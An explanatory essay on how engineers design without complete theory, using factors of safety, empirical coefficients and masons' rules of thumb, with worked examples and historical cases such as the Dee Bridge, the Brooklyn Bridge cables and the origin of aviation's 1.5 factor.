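# Engineering with incomplete theory: factors of safety, empirical constants and rules of thumb

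## What do engineers do when theory cannot supply a number?

Engineering design means choosing the shape, size and material of a thing before anyone makes it. Most of these choices end in numbers, such as the depth of a beam, the power of a pump or the width of a foundation. Physics supplies many of these numbers, and for the rest engineers use empirical constants and factors of safety. An empirical constant (or coefficient) is a number in a design formula that comes from measurement rather than theory. A factor of safety is the strength of a part divided by the load the engineer expects it to carry. The rule of thumb, which is older than both, is a design rule that builders keep because it has worked, whether or not anyone can say why.

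Builders worked this way long before they had a science to draw on, and they continued to do so afterward. The engineer and historian Henry Petroski, in *Reference Guide on Engineering Practice and Methods*, a chapter for American judges, points out that steam engines were running well before anyone had worked out thermodynamics, and that the engines prompted the science. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Engineering* (2025), a later chapter for the same readers, says that scientists try to reduce uncertainty, while engineers proceed despite it and make allowances, since their deadlines and budgets rarely let them wait for full understanding.

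### Three situations

Sometimes nothing is missing. Suppose a steel beam rests on a support at each end and carries a load *P* at its middle. Theory gives the sag at midspan as an explicit formula, which engineers call a closed-form solution:

δ = *PL*³ / 48*EI*

Here *L* is the span, *E* is the stiffness of the steel, and *I* measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. With a load of 10 kilonewtons (about the weight of a tonne), a span of 4 metres, and typical values for a modest steel beam (*E* = 200 gigapascals, *I* = 2,000 cm⁴), the sag is 3.3 millimetres. Doubling the span multiplies the sag by eight, to about 27 millimetres. The problem has one right answer, whoever does the sum, which Petroski treats as the mark of analysis as opposed to design. *E* has to be measured, but a test on a small bar in a laboratory gives a value that holds for any beam of that steel.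 The formula applies only to a slender beam with a small sag and no permanent bend, and the engineer can check these conditions.

Water flow in a pipe is harder to calculate. The equations that govern it, the Navier–Stokes equations, date from the first half of the nineteenth century and are not in doubt. For slow, smooth flow down a straight pipe, they also yield a simple formula. But the flow reliably stays smooth only while the Reynolds number is below roughly 2,000. This number is the water's speed times the pipe's diameter, divided by the water's kinematic viscosity, which measures how strongly it resists flowing relative to its density. Water moving at one metre per second through a 100-millimetre pipe has a Reynolds number of about 100,000, so the flow is turbulent, full of eddies of many sizes that pass energy to one another. A computer can follow the eddies step by step, but it has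 to resolve the smallest of them, and the amount of computation rises steeply with the Reynolds number. Nobody sizes a water main this way because the answer would not arrive in time to order the pipe.

For foundations and floors, the calculation may be easy, but its inputs are uncertain. Five boreholes, each 100 millimetres across and 20 metres deep, on a site 50 metres square sample less than one part in 60,000 of the ground that will carry the building. The designer has not met the crew who will pour the concrete and does not know whether it will rain that day. Future loads are even harder to know. Petroski gives the example of library floors. Designers typically assumed that bookstacks would load an upper floor with about 150 pounds per square foot, but libraries later ran short of space and became interested in compact shelving, which can raise the load to 300 pounds or more. A designer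 in the 1950s could not have used structural theory to predict what librarians would want to buy decades later.

Engineers can find some other missing inputs by repeated calculation. In a long bridge, the steel's own weight may be over 80 percent of the total load, and nobody knows that weight until the design exists. So engineers guess it, size the members, add up their weight, and repeat until the guess and the result agree. This method can't supply the traffic load, which engineers have to assume. For the George Washington Bridge, which opened in New York in 1931, they could have assumed heavy trucks nose to tail in every lane. They rejected that load as not credible, which was a judgement about drivers and budgets rather than mechanics. In Petroski's account, the bridge might not have been built when it was if they had designed for it.

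### A best estimate and a deliberate error

The two substitutes do different jobs, and choosing a pump involves both. Suppose a building needs 10 litres of water a second in a roof tank 15 metres up, through 200 metres of 100-millimetre pipe. The pump has to lift the water 15 metres and overcome friction along the pipe. Because the flow is turbulent, the engineer takes a friction coefficient from measurements on earlier pipes. In this case it is 0.02, which gives a loss equivalent to another 3.3 metres of height. She looks for a pump that can deliver the flow against about 18.3 metres.

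She wants that coefficient to be accurate. If it is too low, the tank fills slowly. If she doubles it to be careful, she buys a pump that is too big and pays for the wasted electricity as long as it runs. She may well add a small allowance, but the best estimate is the sensible starting point because an error in either direction causes problems.

For the pipe wall, suppose the worst pressure the engineer expects is 6 bar, including the surge when a valve slams shut. She might choose a pipe that bursts at no less than 24 bar. She sets that figure deliberately high, rather than estimating a pressure the pipe will face, because wasting some metal on a thick wall is better than flooding the building. Engineers sometimes call this margin a "factor of ignorance" because, as *An Engineer's Alphabet* explains, it has to cover unknown contingencies (Petroski, 2011).

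In practice, the coefficients printed in handbooks often already include a safety margin, and an engineer who does not realise this will add a second one.

Engineers can base much of a design on measurements, with little theory to explain them. The engineer Bill Hammack (2021) describes in *Reclaiming Engineering in the Minds of the Public* how Charles Parsons built the first successful steam turbine in the 1880s. Earlier inventors had let the steam expand all at once, and it spun their machines to pieces. Parsons let it expand gradually past about thirty bladed wheels, so he needed to know its volume at each stage. He took the volumes from tables of measurements that the French scientist Henri Victor Regnault, who disliked theory, had spent nearly thirty years compiling. Parsons also needed some theory, and used the physicist William Rankine's method to calculate the steam's speed from those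 measurements. Even with these figures, he took ten years to produce a working machine.

### Masons' proportions and Galileo's objection

Medieval masons relied on proportions rather than handbooks of coefficients or calculated margins. In *Galileo was Wrong*, the construction historian Santiago Huerta (2006) describes late Gothic rules that derive every part of a church from the span of the choir vault. The wall is one-tenth of the span and the buttress that props it is three-tenths, so a choir 10 metres wide gets a 1-metre wall and 3-metre buttresses.

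The mason could find the depth of a buttress without arithmetic. In a method that Hammack describes, he laid a rope along the curve of the arch, folded it in three, and marked the curve at each third. He then stretched a straight line from one mark down to the nearer foot of the arch and continued it outwards by the same length. The sideways distance from the foot to the end of the line was the depth of the buttress. On a round arch, the mark is exactly a quarter of the span in from the foot, so the buttress is a quarter of the span deep. A pointed arch gives slightly less, down to about 0.22 of the span, which is appropriate because a steeper arch pushes less hard on its supports. This variation is probably why Hammack puts the proportion at a little over a fifth and Huerta at nearly a quarter.

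Engineers still use rules of this type. Engineering New Zealand's *What are rules of thumb* gives one for timber-pole retaining walls, in which each pole is sunk as deep as the wall is high, the pole's diameter is a tenth of that height, and the poles are about a metre apart. The engineer who offers the rule uses it as a check, and wants to know why if a design comes out differently. He adds that it stops working when the ground behind the wall slopes too steeply, and changes when there is extra load on top.

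The same proportion can hold for a chapel and a cathedral because the stability of masonry under its own weight depends on form, not size. Stonework resists squeezing well but hardly resists pulling. The weight of an arch travels down through the stones along a path called the line of thrust, and the arch stands as long as that path can stay inside the masonry. If a builder enlarges the whole arch, every stone gets heavier in the same ratio and the path keeps its shape. Huerta puts the thinnest semicircular arch that can stand at about one-eighteenth of its span, and builders usually doubled that thickness. For the same reason, a small model made of blocks is a fair guide to the full-sized vault, as Huerta notes in *Block models of the masonry arch and vault*.

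In 1638 Galileo attacked the idea of designing by proportion in *Two New Sciences*, a dialogue whose opening pages the physicist Michael Fowler reproduces in *Galileo on Scaling*. A workman in the Venetian arsenal has told the speakers that a big ship needs heavier bracing at its launch than a small one, or it may break under its own weight. One speaker finds this absurd. He argues that mechanics rests on geometry, and a large triangle has the same properties as a small one, so a large machine with the same proportions should be just as strong. Galileo's spokesman replies that it will be weaker, even if its material has no flaws.

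A sandstone column 10 metres tall with a base of one square metre weighs 200 kilonewtons, if the stone weighs 20 kilonewtons per cubic metre. Doubling every dimension multiplies the volume, and so the weight, by two cubed, to 1,600 kilonewtons. The area of the base, which carries the weight, grows only by two squared, to 4 square metres. The load on each square metre therefore doubles from 200 to 400 kilonewtons, which halves the column's reserve of strength. Another doubling in size would halve it again. Engineers call this the square-cube law.

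Galileo concluded that nobody could build ships, palaces or temples of enormous size. This was reasonable for ships but too strong for temples, as the same column shows. Medium sandstone crushes at about 20,000 kilonewtons per square metre, so the small column had a hundredfold reserve and the large one still has a fiftyfold reserve. Huerta finds similar reserves in real buildings, where the average stress is typically a tenth or a hundredth of what would crush the stone, so the law holds for a cathedral but hardly limits its size.

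It can even mislead. Huerta calculates that an arch spanning 18 metres must be at least about one metre thick to stand. A designer who considered only crushing would add 80 millimetres, leaving the arch on the verge of collapse, while the traditional rule would add a whole metre. For the same sandstone, stressed to a fifth of its crushing strength, Huerta finds that strength governs the design instead of stability only when the span reaches about 128 metres, roughly three times the 43-metre span of the Pantheon's dome in Rome.

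Huerta also argues that the old rules must have been sound because the great buildings are still standing. This argument is weaker because it leaves out the buildings that fell, but the mechanical argument does not depend on it.

The masons did not know any of this. Hammack calculates that a stone column would have to reach 6,500 feet before it crushed the stones at its base, and the spire of Salisbury Cathedral, the tallest in his comparison, is 404 feet high. The rule worked because the masons never built close to that limit. Hammack says that a skyscraper sized by the same rule would collapse before it was finished.

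### Scatter and ignorance

A coefficient or a margin has to cover two sorts of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is natural scatter, such as the slightly different loads at which a hundred bricks from one kiln will fail. Epistemic uncertainty is a gap in what the engineer knows, because too few bricks have been tested, for example, or because the engineer has the wrong idea of how a wall fails. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) class uncertainty as epistemic if the person building the model can see a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory if not. The uncertainty in a concrete column's strength is therefore aleatory while the column is being designed, but becomes epistemic once it is standing, because somebody can then drill out a sample and test it.

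Most real cases involve both kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) uses wind as an example. Gusts will vary however much engineers study them. But engineers can only estimate how much they vary from a limited run of records, and a longer run would improve the estimate.

An error in the estimated average strength can change the calculated chance of failure, even if the scatter is known correctly. Li and colleagues consider a structure with an average strength of 50 units (standard deviation 10) and an average load of 20 (standard deviation 4). If those figures are right, the chance of failure is about 1 in 370. If the true average strength is 45 and the engineer has tested too few samples to notice, the chance is about 1 in 100 with the same scatter.

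More testing may not reveal a mechanism that engineers are unaware of, because they do not test for effects they have not thought of. Petroski describes how designers of long suspension bridges in the 1930s assumed that wind would only push the deck sideways, and made it stiff enough to resist the push. They did not consider that wind might set the deck moving in other ways, so their calculations included no margin for it. In 1940 the wind destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State.

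The masons understood the mechanisms at work in their structures no better than the bridge designers did, and they had far less theory. Yet their rule worked for centuries, for spans that varied by a factor of three or more, while the bridge lasted a few months. Both trades based sound practice on what had stood up before. When can an engineer trust a measured constant, a margin or an old proportion in place of a theory that nobody has?

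## How does a factor of safety work, and what does it cover?

A part's achieved factor of safety is the actual ratio of its strength to its load. Its required factor is the minimum set by a code, a customer or the designer's own firm. *Factors of safety* (Dr. Drang, 2025) describes a one-inch wire rope that breaks at 103,400 pounds and carries a 20,000-pound load, which gives an achieved factor of 5.17. If the owner requires a factor of 5, the rope narrowly passes.

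The margin of safety measures how far the strength exceeds the factored load, which is the expected load times the required factor. It is the strength divided by the factored load, minus one. For the rope this gives 103,400 / (5 × 20,000) − 1, or 0.034. A margin of zero is a bare pass and a negative margin is a fail. *White Paper on Factors of Safety* (Raju, Stadler and colleagues, 2012) points out that many textbooks outside aerospace leave out the required factor and subtract one from the achieved factor. By that definition the same rope has a margin of 4.17.

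Engineers can also apply the required factor to the material, which gives the same answer. They divide the material's strength by the factor to get an allowable stress (stress is force per unit of area), then make the part big enough to keep the stress below that limit.

### Sizing a rod

Suppose a round steel rod has to hold up 100 kilonewtons, the weight of about ten tonnes. It can fail by yielding, which means stretching permanently, or by breaking. Yielding is usually less disastrous than breaking, so engineers set a separate factor for each.

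The steel in this example is 1025, a mild steel common in 1920s aircraft. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, list its yield strength as 36,000 pounds per square inch (248 newtons per square millimetre) and its breaking strength as 55,000 pounds per square inch (379 newtons per square millimetre). The required factors are 1.25 against yielding and 2.0 against breaking, which NASA allowed for some untested space-station parts.

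| Step | Yielding | Breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the steel (N/mm²) | 248 | 379 |
| Required factor | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Allowable stress: strength ÷ factor (N/mm²) | 198 | 190 |
| Area needed: 100,000 N ÷ allowable stress (mm²) | 504 | 528 |
| Achieved factor of a 28 mm rod (616 mm²) | 1.53 | 2.33 |
| Margin of safety | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The requirement that the rod not break determines its size, because it takes more steel to meet. A 26-millimetre rod would be just strong enough, but if the supplier stocks only 25- and 28-millimetre rods, the engineer buys the 28, which gives the reserve shown in the last two rows.

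A hanging rod is about as simple as structures get. A horizontal beam can fail in several ways, and the engineer has to check each one. Dr. Drang lists permanent bending, sideways twisting, local buckling of the thin parts, and failure of the bolts or welds. The beam is acceptable only if the lowest of these margins is high enough, so a large margin against bending doesn't make up for a weak bolt.

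### Limit load and ultimate load

Aircraft designers apply the factor to the load. The limit load is the largest load they expect in service, and the ultimate load is the limit load times the required factor. US law sets the factor for airliners at 1.5, a figure that came from experience rather than calculation. If the limit load on a wing is 1,000 kilonewtons, the wing must take 1,000 kilonewtons without harmful permanent bending and 1,500 without breaking. The terms date from 1936, when A. Epstein was writing a specification for the US Army Air Corps and found "applied load" and "design load" ambiguous. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history for the US Air Force, credits him with proposing the new terms.

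Pilots are not meant to use the 500 kilonewtons in between. If a flight exceeds limit load and may have permanently bent part of the aircraft, mechanics have to inspect it and make any necessary repairs before it flies again. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific, rolled, and dived 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes. The people on board felt forces of up to five times their own weight, but the aircraft survived. In 1966 turbulence over Gotemba, Japan, loaded a BOAC Boeing 707 far beyond its design limit, and the aircraft broke up.

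### What the 1.5 is for

The NASA briefing *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) lists three things that the factor covers. Two are a load above the limit, as in the dive and the gust, and the extra bending under such a load, which can take a wing or tail beyond the shape its designers allowed for.

The remaining item is metal thinner than the analysis assumed. A spacecraft has tens of thousands of parts, so analysts assume a thickness for each instead of measuring it. For most Shuttle parts where strength governed the design, they could use the average thickness on the drawing or 1.10 times the minimum, whichever was less. If a drawing specifies a sheet of 2 millimetres, give or take 0.2, the analyst may assume 1.98 millimetres, but the actual sheet may be 1.8 millimetres thick and still within tolerance. In plain tension, its real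 factor of safety is then 1.5 × 1.8 / 1.98, or about 1.36.

Modlin and Zipay exclude errors in the analysis, poor design, variation in the material, and manufacturing errors such as misdrilled holes or the wrong alloy from what the factor of safety covers. In a longer paper with Larsen, they explain that engineers already take material strengths from the low end of the test results (the strictest standard value is one that at least 99 percent of the metal should exceed), so they don't reserve any of the 1.5 factor for weak metal. Inspectors are responsible for catching badly made parts, and if the factor keeps one from failing, that is "merely a serendipitous occurrence".

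Zipay and colleagues also argue that a factor of 2.0 cannot replace a test. A high factor cannot correct a wrong idea of how load travels through a structure. NASA had accepted 2.0 for a few early payloads, and many engineers came to treat it as a rule.

Raju and colleagues, also at NASA, nearly reverse the list. They say the factor covers variation in materials, workmanship and the limits of analysis, but not uncertainty about external loads. Modlin and Zipay replied that the white paper contained errors. Petroski's account is broader than either and includes exceptional loads, weak batches of material, uneven workmanship and theory that engineers do not fully understand. The physicist Richard Feynman also names excess loads, unknown loads and flaws in the material in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger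 in 1986.

Part of this disagreement is about how to allocate spare strength. Spare strength is the same whatever uses it up. A rod that is 10 percent weak and a rod that carries 11 percent too much have both lost a tenth of their factor. So Petroski and Feynman are right about what the reserve can do. Modlin and Zipay are concerned with what an engineer may plan to use it for. Their industry has separate safeguards for most other uncertainties, including statistical strengths, inspection, ground tests and supplementary factors for castings and fittings. If an analyst relies on the factor of 1.5 to cover a careless model, that reserve is no longer available for a gust. The British engineers who designed iron railway bridges in the 1840s had few such safeguards, and Petroski reports that leading ones used factors from 3 to 7.

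The two NASA papers still differ on loads. Raju and colleagues define an airframe's limit load as the highest load that a component meets in the life of the fleet, which leaves no higher load for the factor to cover. But designers have to predict the limit load, and aircraft have exceeded the prediction, so Modlin and Zipay have the better case on this point. Their claim that the factor doesn't cover weak material is harder to defend as an account of its history, because Muller and Schmid, whose work they draw on, conclude only that the factor "still covers many contingencies".

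Feynman's main complaint was that officials claimed a safety factor of three for the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the Shuttle's booster rockets, when the rings had none. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rings to a depth of one-third of their radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep, and officials took the ratio of the two depths as the safety factor. But the designers had not meant the rings to erode. Feynman argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed and there is no factor of safety, even though the bridge is still standing.

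### Allowances that multiply

A project with many safeguards can end up with more margin than anyone chose, because each specialist adds a little. Take the rod again with a required factor of 1.5 against breaking. Suppose the engineer who estimates the load adds 15 percent, the one who models the structure adds 10 percent, the handbook strength is 10 percent below the steel's average, and the nearest stock size has 10 percent more area than necessary. These allowances multiply:

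1.5 × 1.15 × 1.10 × 1.10 / 0.90 = 2.3

An average rod will hold 2.3 times the load that the first engineer actually expected, although the documented factor is 1.5. ECSS (2019), the European body for space standards, names some of these allowances separately, so anyone who checks the calculation can find them. Its "model factor" covers uncertainty in how well the mathematics represents the structure, and its "project factor" covers the possibility that the design will change or grow.

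Modlin and Zipay advise against general uncertainty factors of this sort, because it is easier to add metal to a design later than to take it out. Removing weight cost about $10,000 a pound on the Apollo lunar module and $50,000 a pound on the Shuttle, where removing 100 surplus pounds would therefore cost $5 million.

Managers who want a lighter structure sometimes ask for a lower factor instead. This saves less than they might expect. Zipay and colleagues use a relation in which structural weight *W* rises with the required factor *n* like this:

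*W* ∝ *n*^0.604

Lowering the factor of safety from 1.5 to 1.4 multiplies the airframe's weight by (1.4/1.5)^0.604, or 0.959, saving about 4 percent. Lowering it to 1.25 saves about 10 percent. A rod sized only to avoid breaking would save 6.7 percent in going from 1.5 to 1.4. An airframe saves less, presumably because stiffness, or the thinnest sheet that is practical to handle, sets the size of many of its parts.

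The exponent is itself an empirical constant. It comes from aluminium aeroplanes of the 1930s and 1940s, so applying it to a modern spacecraft takes it outside its tested range. It also holds only for materials whose breaking strength is less than 1.5 times their yield strength, as the steel rod illustrates. With the usual aircraft factors, 1.0 on yielding and 1.5 on breaking, the rod needs 403 square millimetres to avoid yielding and 396 to avoid breaking. Yielding therefore sets the rod's size, and cutting the breaking factor from 1.5 to 1.4 would not reduce the material needed.

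Zipay and colleagues also give a deliberately simple estimate of the safety lost by lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4. They assume that loads follow a bell curve centered on zero, that the limit load is three standard deviations out, and that every part breaks at exactly its ultimate load. A factor of 1.5 puts the breaking point at 4.5 standard deviations, which about 3 loads in a million exceed. A factor of 1.4 puts it at 4.2, which about 13 in a million exceed. NASA accepts 1.4 for spacecraft but has made up for some of the difference by making the limit load harder to exceed, for example by updating the Shuttle's flight software on launch day to control loads during ascent.

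### The wire in the Brooklyn Bridge

Washington Roebling had much less evidence to work from when he specified the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge in the 1870s. Nobody had hung a large bridge from steel wire before, and he gave the cables a factor of six. In his January 1877 report as chief engineer of the New York & Brooklyn Bridge, he explained that this factor had to allow for decay of the wire, imperfections in the making of the cables and the extra load that bridges nearly always acquire. It also had to keep the wire from stretching permanently. The masonry that holds down the ends of the cables had a factor of about 2½, because it depended only on granite and gravity.

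The bridge's trustees gave the wire contract to J. Lloyd Haigh, whom Roebling distrusted. Roebling told his inspectors to check every ring of wire at Haigh's works. The Daily Beast's *Corruption Was Built Into the Brooklyn Bridge* describes how Haigh evaded them. A wagon of approved wire would leave with its certificate and stop where Haigh kept the rejected wire, and its load was swapped there. The rejected wire then went to the bridge, while the approved wire returned to the mill to pass inspection again. An inspector eventually noticed that the pile of rejects never grew.

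By the time Roebling reported the fraud in July 1878, as much as 221 tons of rejected wire was in the cables, according to *Brooklyn Bridge, Part 2* (Griggs, 2016), and it could not be removed. Roebling told the trustees that a margin of "at least five times" remained, as quoted in *The Brooklyn Bridge Experiment* (Sayenga, 2018). The figure of four in some accounts did not come from him.

A factor of five looks like a cautious estimate. The cables needed about 3,400 tons of wire, so the bad wire made up at most 6.5 percent. If it was spread evenly and had no strength at all, the factor would fall from 6 to 5.6. If it was all in one cable, that cable's factor would fall to about 4.4. But Roebling planned to make all four cables at the same time, and wire that fails an inspection still has some strength.

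Roebling also made Haigh supply 150 extra wires for each cable free of charge, which added nearly 3 percent to the planned 5,282. Sayenga says this extra wire weighed 14 tons in all, but 600 wires would weigh nearly 100 tons by Griggs's figures, so one of the two accounts must be wrong.

Modlin and Zipay would class the bad wire as an error for inspectors to catch, and the bridge's survival as luck. Haigh fooled Roebling's inspectors. But Roebling had given imperfect cables as a reason for the factor of six before he knew of any fraud, and the extra strength was enough even though he had not foreseen how the imperfection would arise. The rejected wire is still in the bridge, and Sayenga notes that nobody knows which cables contain it or what condition it is in under the wrapping.

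## Who chose the numbers, and on what evidence?

Roebling had good reasons for a large factor of safety in his cables, but they don't explain why he chose six rather than five or seven. British railway engineers had been making similar choices for years, and a fatal accident in 1847 revealed how little they agreed.

### The Dee Bridge

Robert Stephenson, one of Britain's leading railway engineers, built a railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester on cast-iron girders spanning 98 feet. Cast iron is strong in compression but weak in tension, so he ran wrought-iron rods along both sides of each girder and tightened them with screws to take the tension. Pole writes in *Life of Robert Stephenson* that the bridge opened in October 1846 and carried trains for seven months. On 24 May 1847 the railway spread about 18 tons of broken stone over the timber deck to protect it from engine cinders. A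 girder broke into three pieces under the next train, the carriages fell into the river, and five people died.

Stephenson told the inquest that a derailed tender must have struck the girder. He had inspected the bridge a few hours earlier and seen nothing wrong. Similar girders had served well elsewhere, and in twenty years he had put up more iron bridges than anyone else in the profession, and none had failed before. Two government referees rejected this explanation. They found that the bridge was strong enough only if the cast iron and the wrought iron shared the load, which was difficult to achieve. Stephenson later largely agreed, writing that such a girder could break before the rods were carrying half their share of the load.

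Leading engineers gave their factors of 3 to 7 to the royal commission that then investigated the use of iron in railway bridges. Petroski puts Stephenson's factors for this type of bridge between 1 and 2, and the Dee bridge's at about 1.5 before the stone was added. Stephenson thought the low factors were justified because dozens of similar bridges were standing. But the Dee bridge was the longest of its type anyone had attempted. The first, built in about 1839, spanned 60 feet.

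Spread evenly over the bridge's twelve girders, the stone added only 1.5 tons to each, less than a tenth of the weight of a locomotive of the time. A girder with a safety factor of 1.5 should have carried that easily. So either the factor overstated the girder's strength, as the referees' finding suggests, or seven months of traffic had weakened the girder. Penn State's *Dee Bridge Collapse* lists metal fatigue among the proposed causes.

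Stephenson urged the commission to collect facts but not to turn them into rules, which would "tend to hamper the profession very much". The commission nevertheless recommended that the greatest load on a bridge should not exceed one-sixth of the stationary load that would break it. By that standard the Dee Bridge needed four times the strength it had. A factor of six was towards the top of the range that engineers were already using, so the commission was in effect asking most designers to be as cautious as the most careful of their colleagues.

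It also condemned trussed cast-iron girders like Stephenson's, according to the National Transport Trust's *Dee Bridge Chester*. Railways continued to use plain cast-iron girders, and several bridges built with them later collapsed, including those at Inverythan and Norwood Junction. Extra thickness gave little protection because, as Pole explains, large castings almost always contained hidden flaws, and the thicker the casting, the less anyone could trust it.

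### A measure of ignorance

In *Factor of Safety*, a 1914 lecture to iron and steel makers, the boiler engineer C. E. Stromeyer said that early engineers had adopted the term to reassure a public nervous of iron structures, though among themselves engineers took it to mean merely a "measure of our ignorance". One of the early engineers, William Fairbairn, seems to have advocated a factor of seven.

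Stromeyer also showed that the same part could have two different factors. Suppose a rectangular steel beam has an elastic limit (the stress beyond which it stays bent) of 10 tons per square inch and breaks at 30. The ratio of the two stresses is 3. But once the outer layers of the beam reach their limit, the inner layers take up more of the load. For a beam of width *b* and depth *h*, the ratio of the breaking load to the load at the elastic limit is therefore:

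(30 × *bh*² / 4) ÷ (10 × *bh*² / 6) = 4.5

If a beam is loaded exactly to its elastic limit, one engineer can give it a factor of safety of 4.5 and another a factor of 3. The commission's witnesses may not all have calculated their factors from the same quantities either.

Stromeyer wanted engineers to derive at least part of the factor from test results. He imagined testing nine pieces from each of three lots of steel. All three lots give way at an average of 15 tons per square inch, but the results scatter differently. He assumed that many small influences act on the strength of steel, each as likely to raise it as to lower it. From this he calculated the strength of the worst piece in about a thousand and used it as his highest safe stress.

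| Range of the nine results (tons per square inch) | Highest safe stress | Average strength ÷ safe stress |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 | 12.5 | 1.2 |
| 13 to 17 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 11 to 19 | 5 | 3 |

The method at least gives a reason for each number, but nine tests cannot confirm what the worst piece in a thousand is like, so the answer depends heavily on the assumed pattern. The method also covers only the metal. Engineers later developed this kind of reasoning into the formal calibration of design codes, but for most of the twentieth century they chose factors in other ways.

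### Why aeroplanes got 1.5

In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his machine to hold about five times his weight. By the 1920s official rules in America set one ultimate load for each type of aircraft, as a multiple of its weight. The rules did not separate the expected load from the factor of safety, but engineers commonly assumed that the ultimate load was about twice the highest load a pilot would ever reach.

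Muller and Schmid describe how flight tests undermined that belief. In 1924 the Army pilot James Doolittle pulled up sharply in a fighter designed to bear 8.5 times its weight, and his instruments recorded a load of 7.8 times its weight. The real factor of safety in that manoeuvre was 1.09. The Air Corps raised the design figure for fighters to 12, but by 1930 another fighter had reached 9, which made its factor 1.33.

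Engineers also measured the loads on that fighter's tail and found that they were two-thirds of the design loads. One report on these data assumed that the factor of safety ought to be 2.0 and so recommended higher design loads, while another assumed 1.5 and so found that the measurements fitted. Muller and Schmid conclude that nobody could have justified either value statistically.

People changed their minds because the aircraft kept coming back undamaged. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps specification, recalled that aeroplanes were reaching two-thirds or more of their ultimate load without structural damage. F. R. Shanley, who worked on the civil rules, favoured 1.5 because it allowed pilots to do more. If a fighter is built to withstand 12 times its weight, a factor of 2.0 limits the pilot to 6 times its weight, while a factor of 1.5 allows 8. The aircraft itself is the same, so the lower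 factor did not penalise designs already in service.

The Air Corps adopted 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and made it a formal requirement for the whole aircraft in March 1934. The civil rules followed that year. The Air Corps did not multiply the highest recorded load by 1.5, because fighters would then have needed an ultimate load factor of 15.75, and the extra weight would have spoiled their performance. The load multiplied by 1.5 was therefore also partly a matter of choice.

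Epstein said that material properties did not decide the factor of 1.5, although a popular explanation is that it is the ratio of aluminium's breaking strength to its yield strength. An alloy with a ratio close to 1.5, 24ST, was coming into use at about that time, but the Air Corps had already used the factor for tail loads, and the older alloy, 17ST, would have given 1.7. Zipay and colleagues add that the other airframe materials of the period did not have a ratio of 1.5. This is their weakest argument, because their own table gives 1.52 for spruce in bending and 1.53 for the 1025 steel in the rod example.

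The ratio of yield load to breaking load gave the choice some support after the fact. If a metal yields at two-thirds of its breaking load, and aircraft come home without a permanent bend, they have probably not gone much beyond two-thirds of their ultimate load. Shanley distrusted even this argument, because struts fail by buckling, which does not depend on that ratio, and members in tension are usually weakest at their joints.

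In 1939 the head of the structures branch at Wright Field, the Air Corps' engineering base, seriously considered lowering the factor of 1.5. If the factor was the ratio of a metal's breaking strength to its yield strength, newer alloys called for a lower value, because they yielded closer to their breaking point. He dropped the idea after hearing that the factor was there to cover fatigue, inexact stress analysis and variations in the thickness of the metal, and that it might also help an aircraft hit by shellfire. These were sensible reasons for keeping a margin, but nobody had used them to calculate 1.5.

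Other countries settled on different values. Germany required 1.8 from 1936, while Britain kept 2.0 until at least that year and was still debating the change during the war, when Montagnon (1944) used flight records to argue for 1.5 throughout. German aircraft might seem to have been 20 percent stronger than American ones. Ebner, in *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements*, a 1957 paper for NATO's aeronautical research group, compared the rules in full and found otherwise. For a very large aircraft, the German limit load was 2.0 times its weight and the American limit load was 2.5:

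Germany: 2.0 × 1.8 = 3.6

United States: 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75

The country with the lower factor of safety required slightly more strength. Ebner concluded that such load factors were empirical quantities with "hardly any physical significance".

### Missiles and spacecraft

The committee that wrote the American specification for guided missiles in the 1950s could not agree on a factor of safety. The Air Force had used values from 1.0 to 1.3 and had informally settled on 1.25. The Navy proposed 1.5 where a failure could endanger people or the launching aircraft, and 1.0 elsewhere. The committee left the value out of its draft so that each service could write in its own. The specification published in 1959 did include 1.25, but Muller and Schmid found no clear record of how anyone had derived it.

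The factor of safety of 1.4 used for spacecraft comes from the X-20 Dyna-Soar, an Air Force spaceplane that never flew. Engineers at an Air Force laboratory were deciding whether its booster rocket needed a factor of 1.5. To save weight, they wanted to load the metal closer to its yield stress, but they were unsure how large pressure vessels would behave under flight loads and heat. They chose 1.4 against breaking and 1.1 against yielding, and intended the two factors to be used together and only for that booster.

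NASA's programmes later accepted the 1.4 with a yield factor of only 1.0. The 1025 steel from the rod example yields at 248 newtons per square millimetre. With a yield factor of 1.1, the allowable stress is 248 / 1.1, or 225. With a factor of 1.0, it rises to 248, so the part can be about 9 percent lighter, but at limit load it is about to stretch permanently. Yielding sets the size in both cases, as it did for the rod under the usual aircraft factors, so the 1.4 has no effect.

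Modlin and Zipay report that in the early 1990s NASA asked structural engineers from all its centres to agree on minimum factors, because projects were paying to verify identical hardware under the centres' different criteria. The group chose 1.4 for metal structures, on both crewed and uncrewed vehicles, by consensus judgement. It also restored some protection against yielding by setting a yield factor of 1.25 where engineers test the actual vehicle that will fly. Designs proved on a separate test article may still use 1.0.

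The factor of 2.0 for untested structures began as a reasonable exception. Early in the Shuttle programme, the Air Force needed to modify payloads that it had tested to ultimate load. NASA agreed that analysis with a factor of 2.0 was enough to certify the modifications. The main structure had passed its test, so engineers had good evidence of how it carried load. Designers of other payloads then adopted the factor for structures that nobody had tested, and it became a rule by habit.

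Engineers never generally agreed on a factor of safety for untested structures. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center recommended 2.6, and engineers had used 3.0 for the untested launch shroud of the Skylab space station. The rules for Constellation, NASA's later crewed exploration programme, stated that no factor removes the need for a test and that engineers must decide each case separately.

### Boilers and pressure vessels

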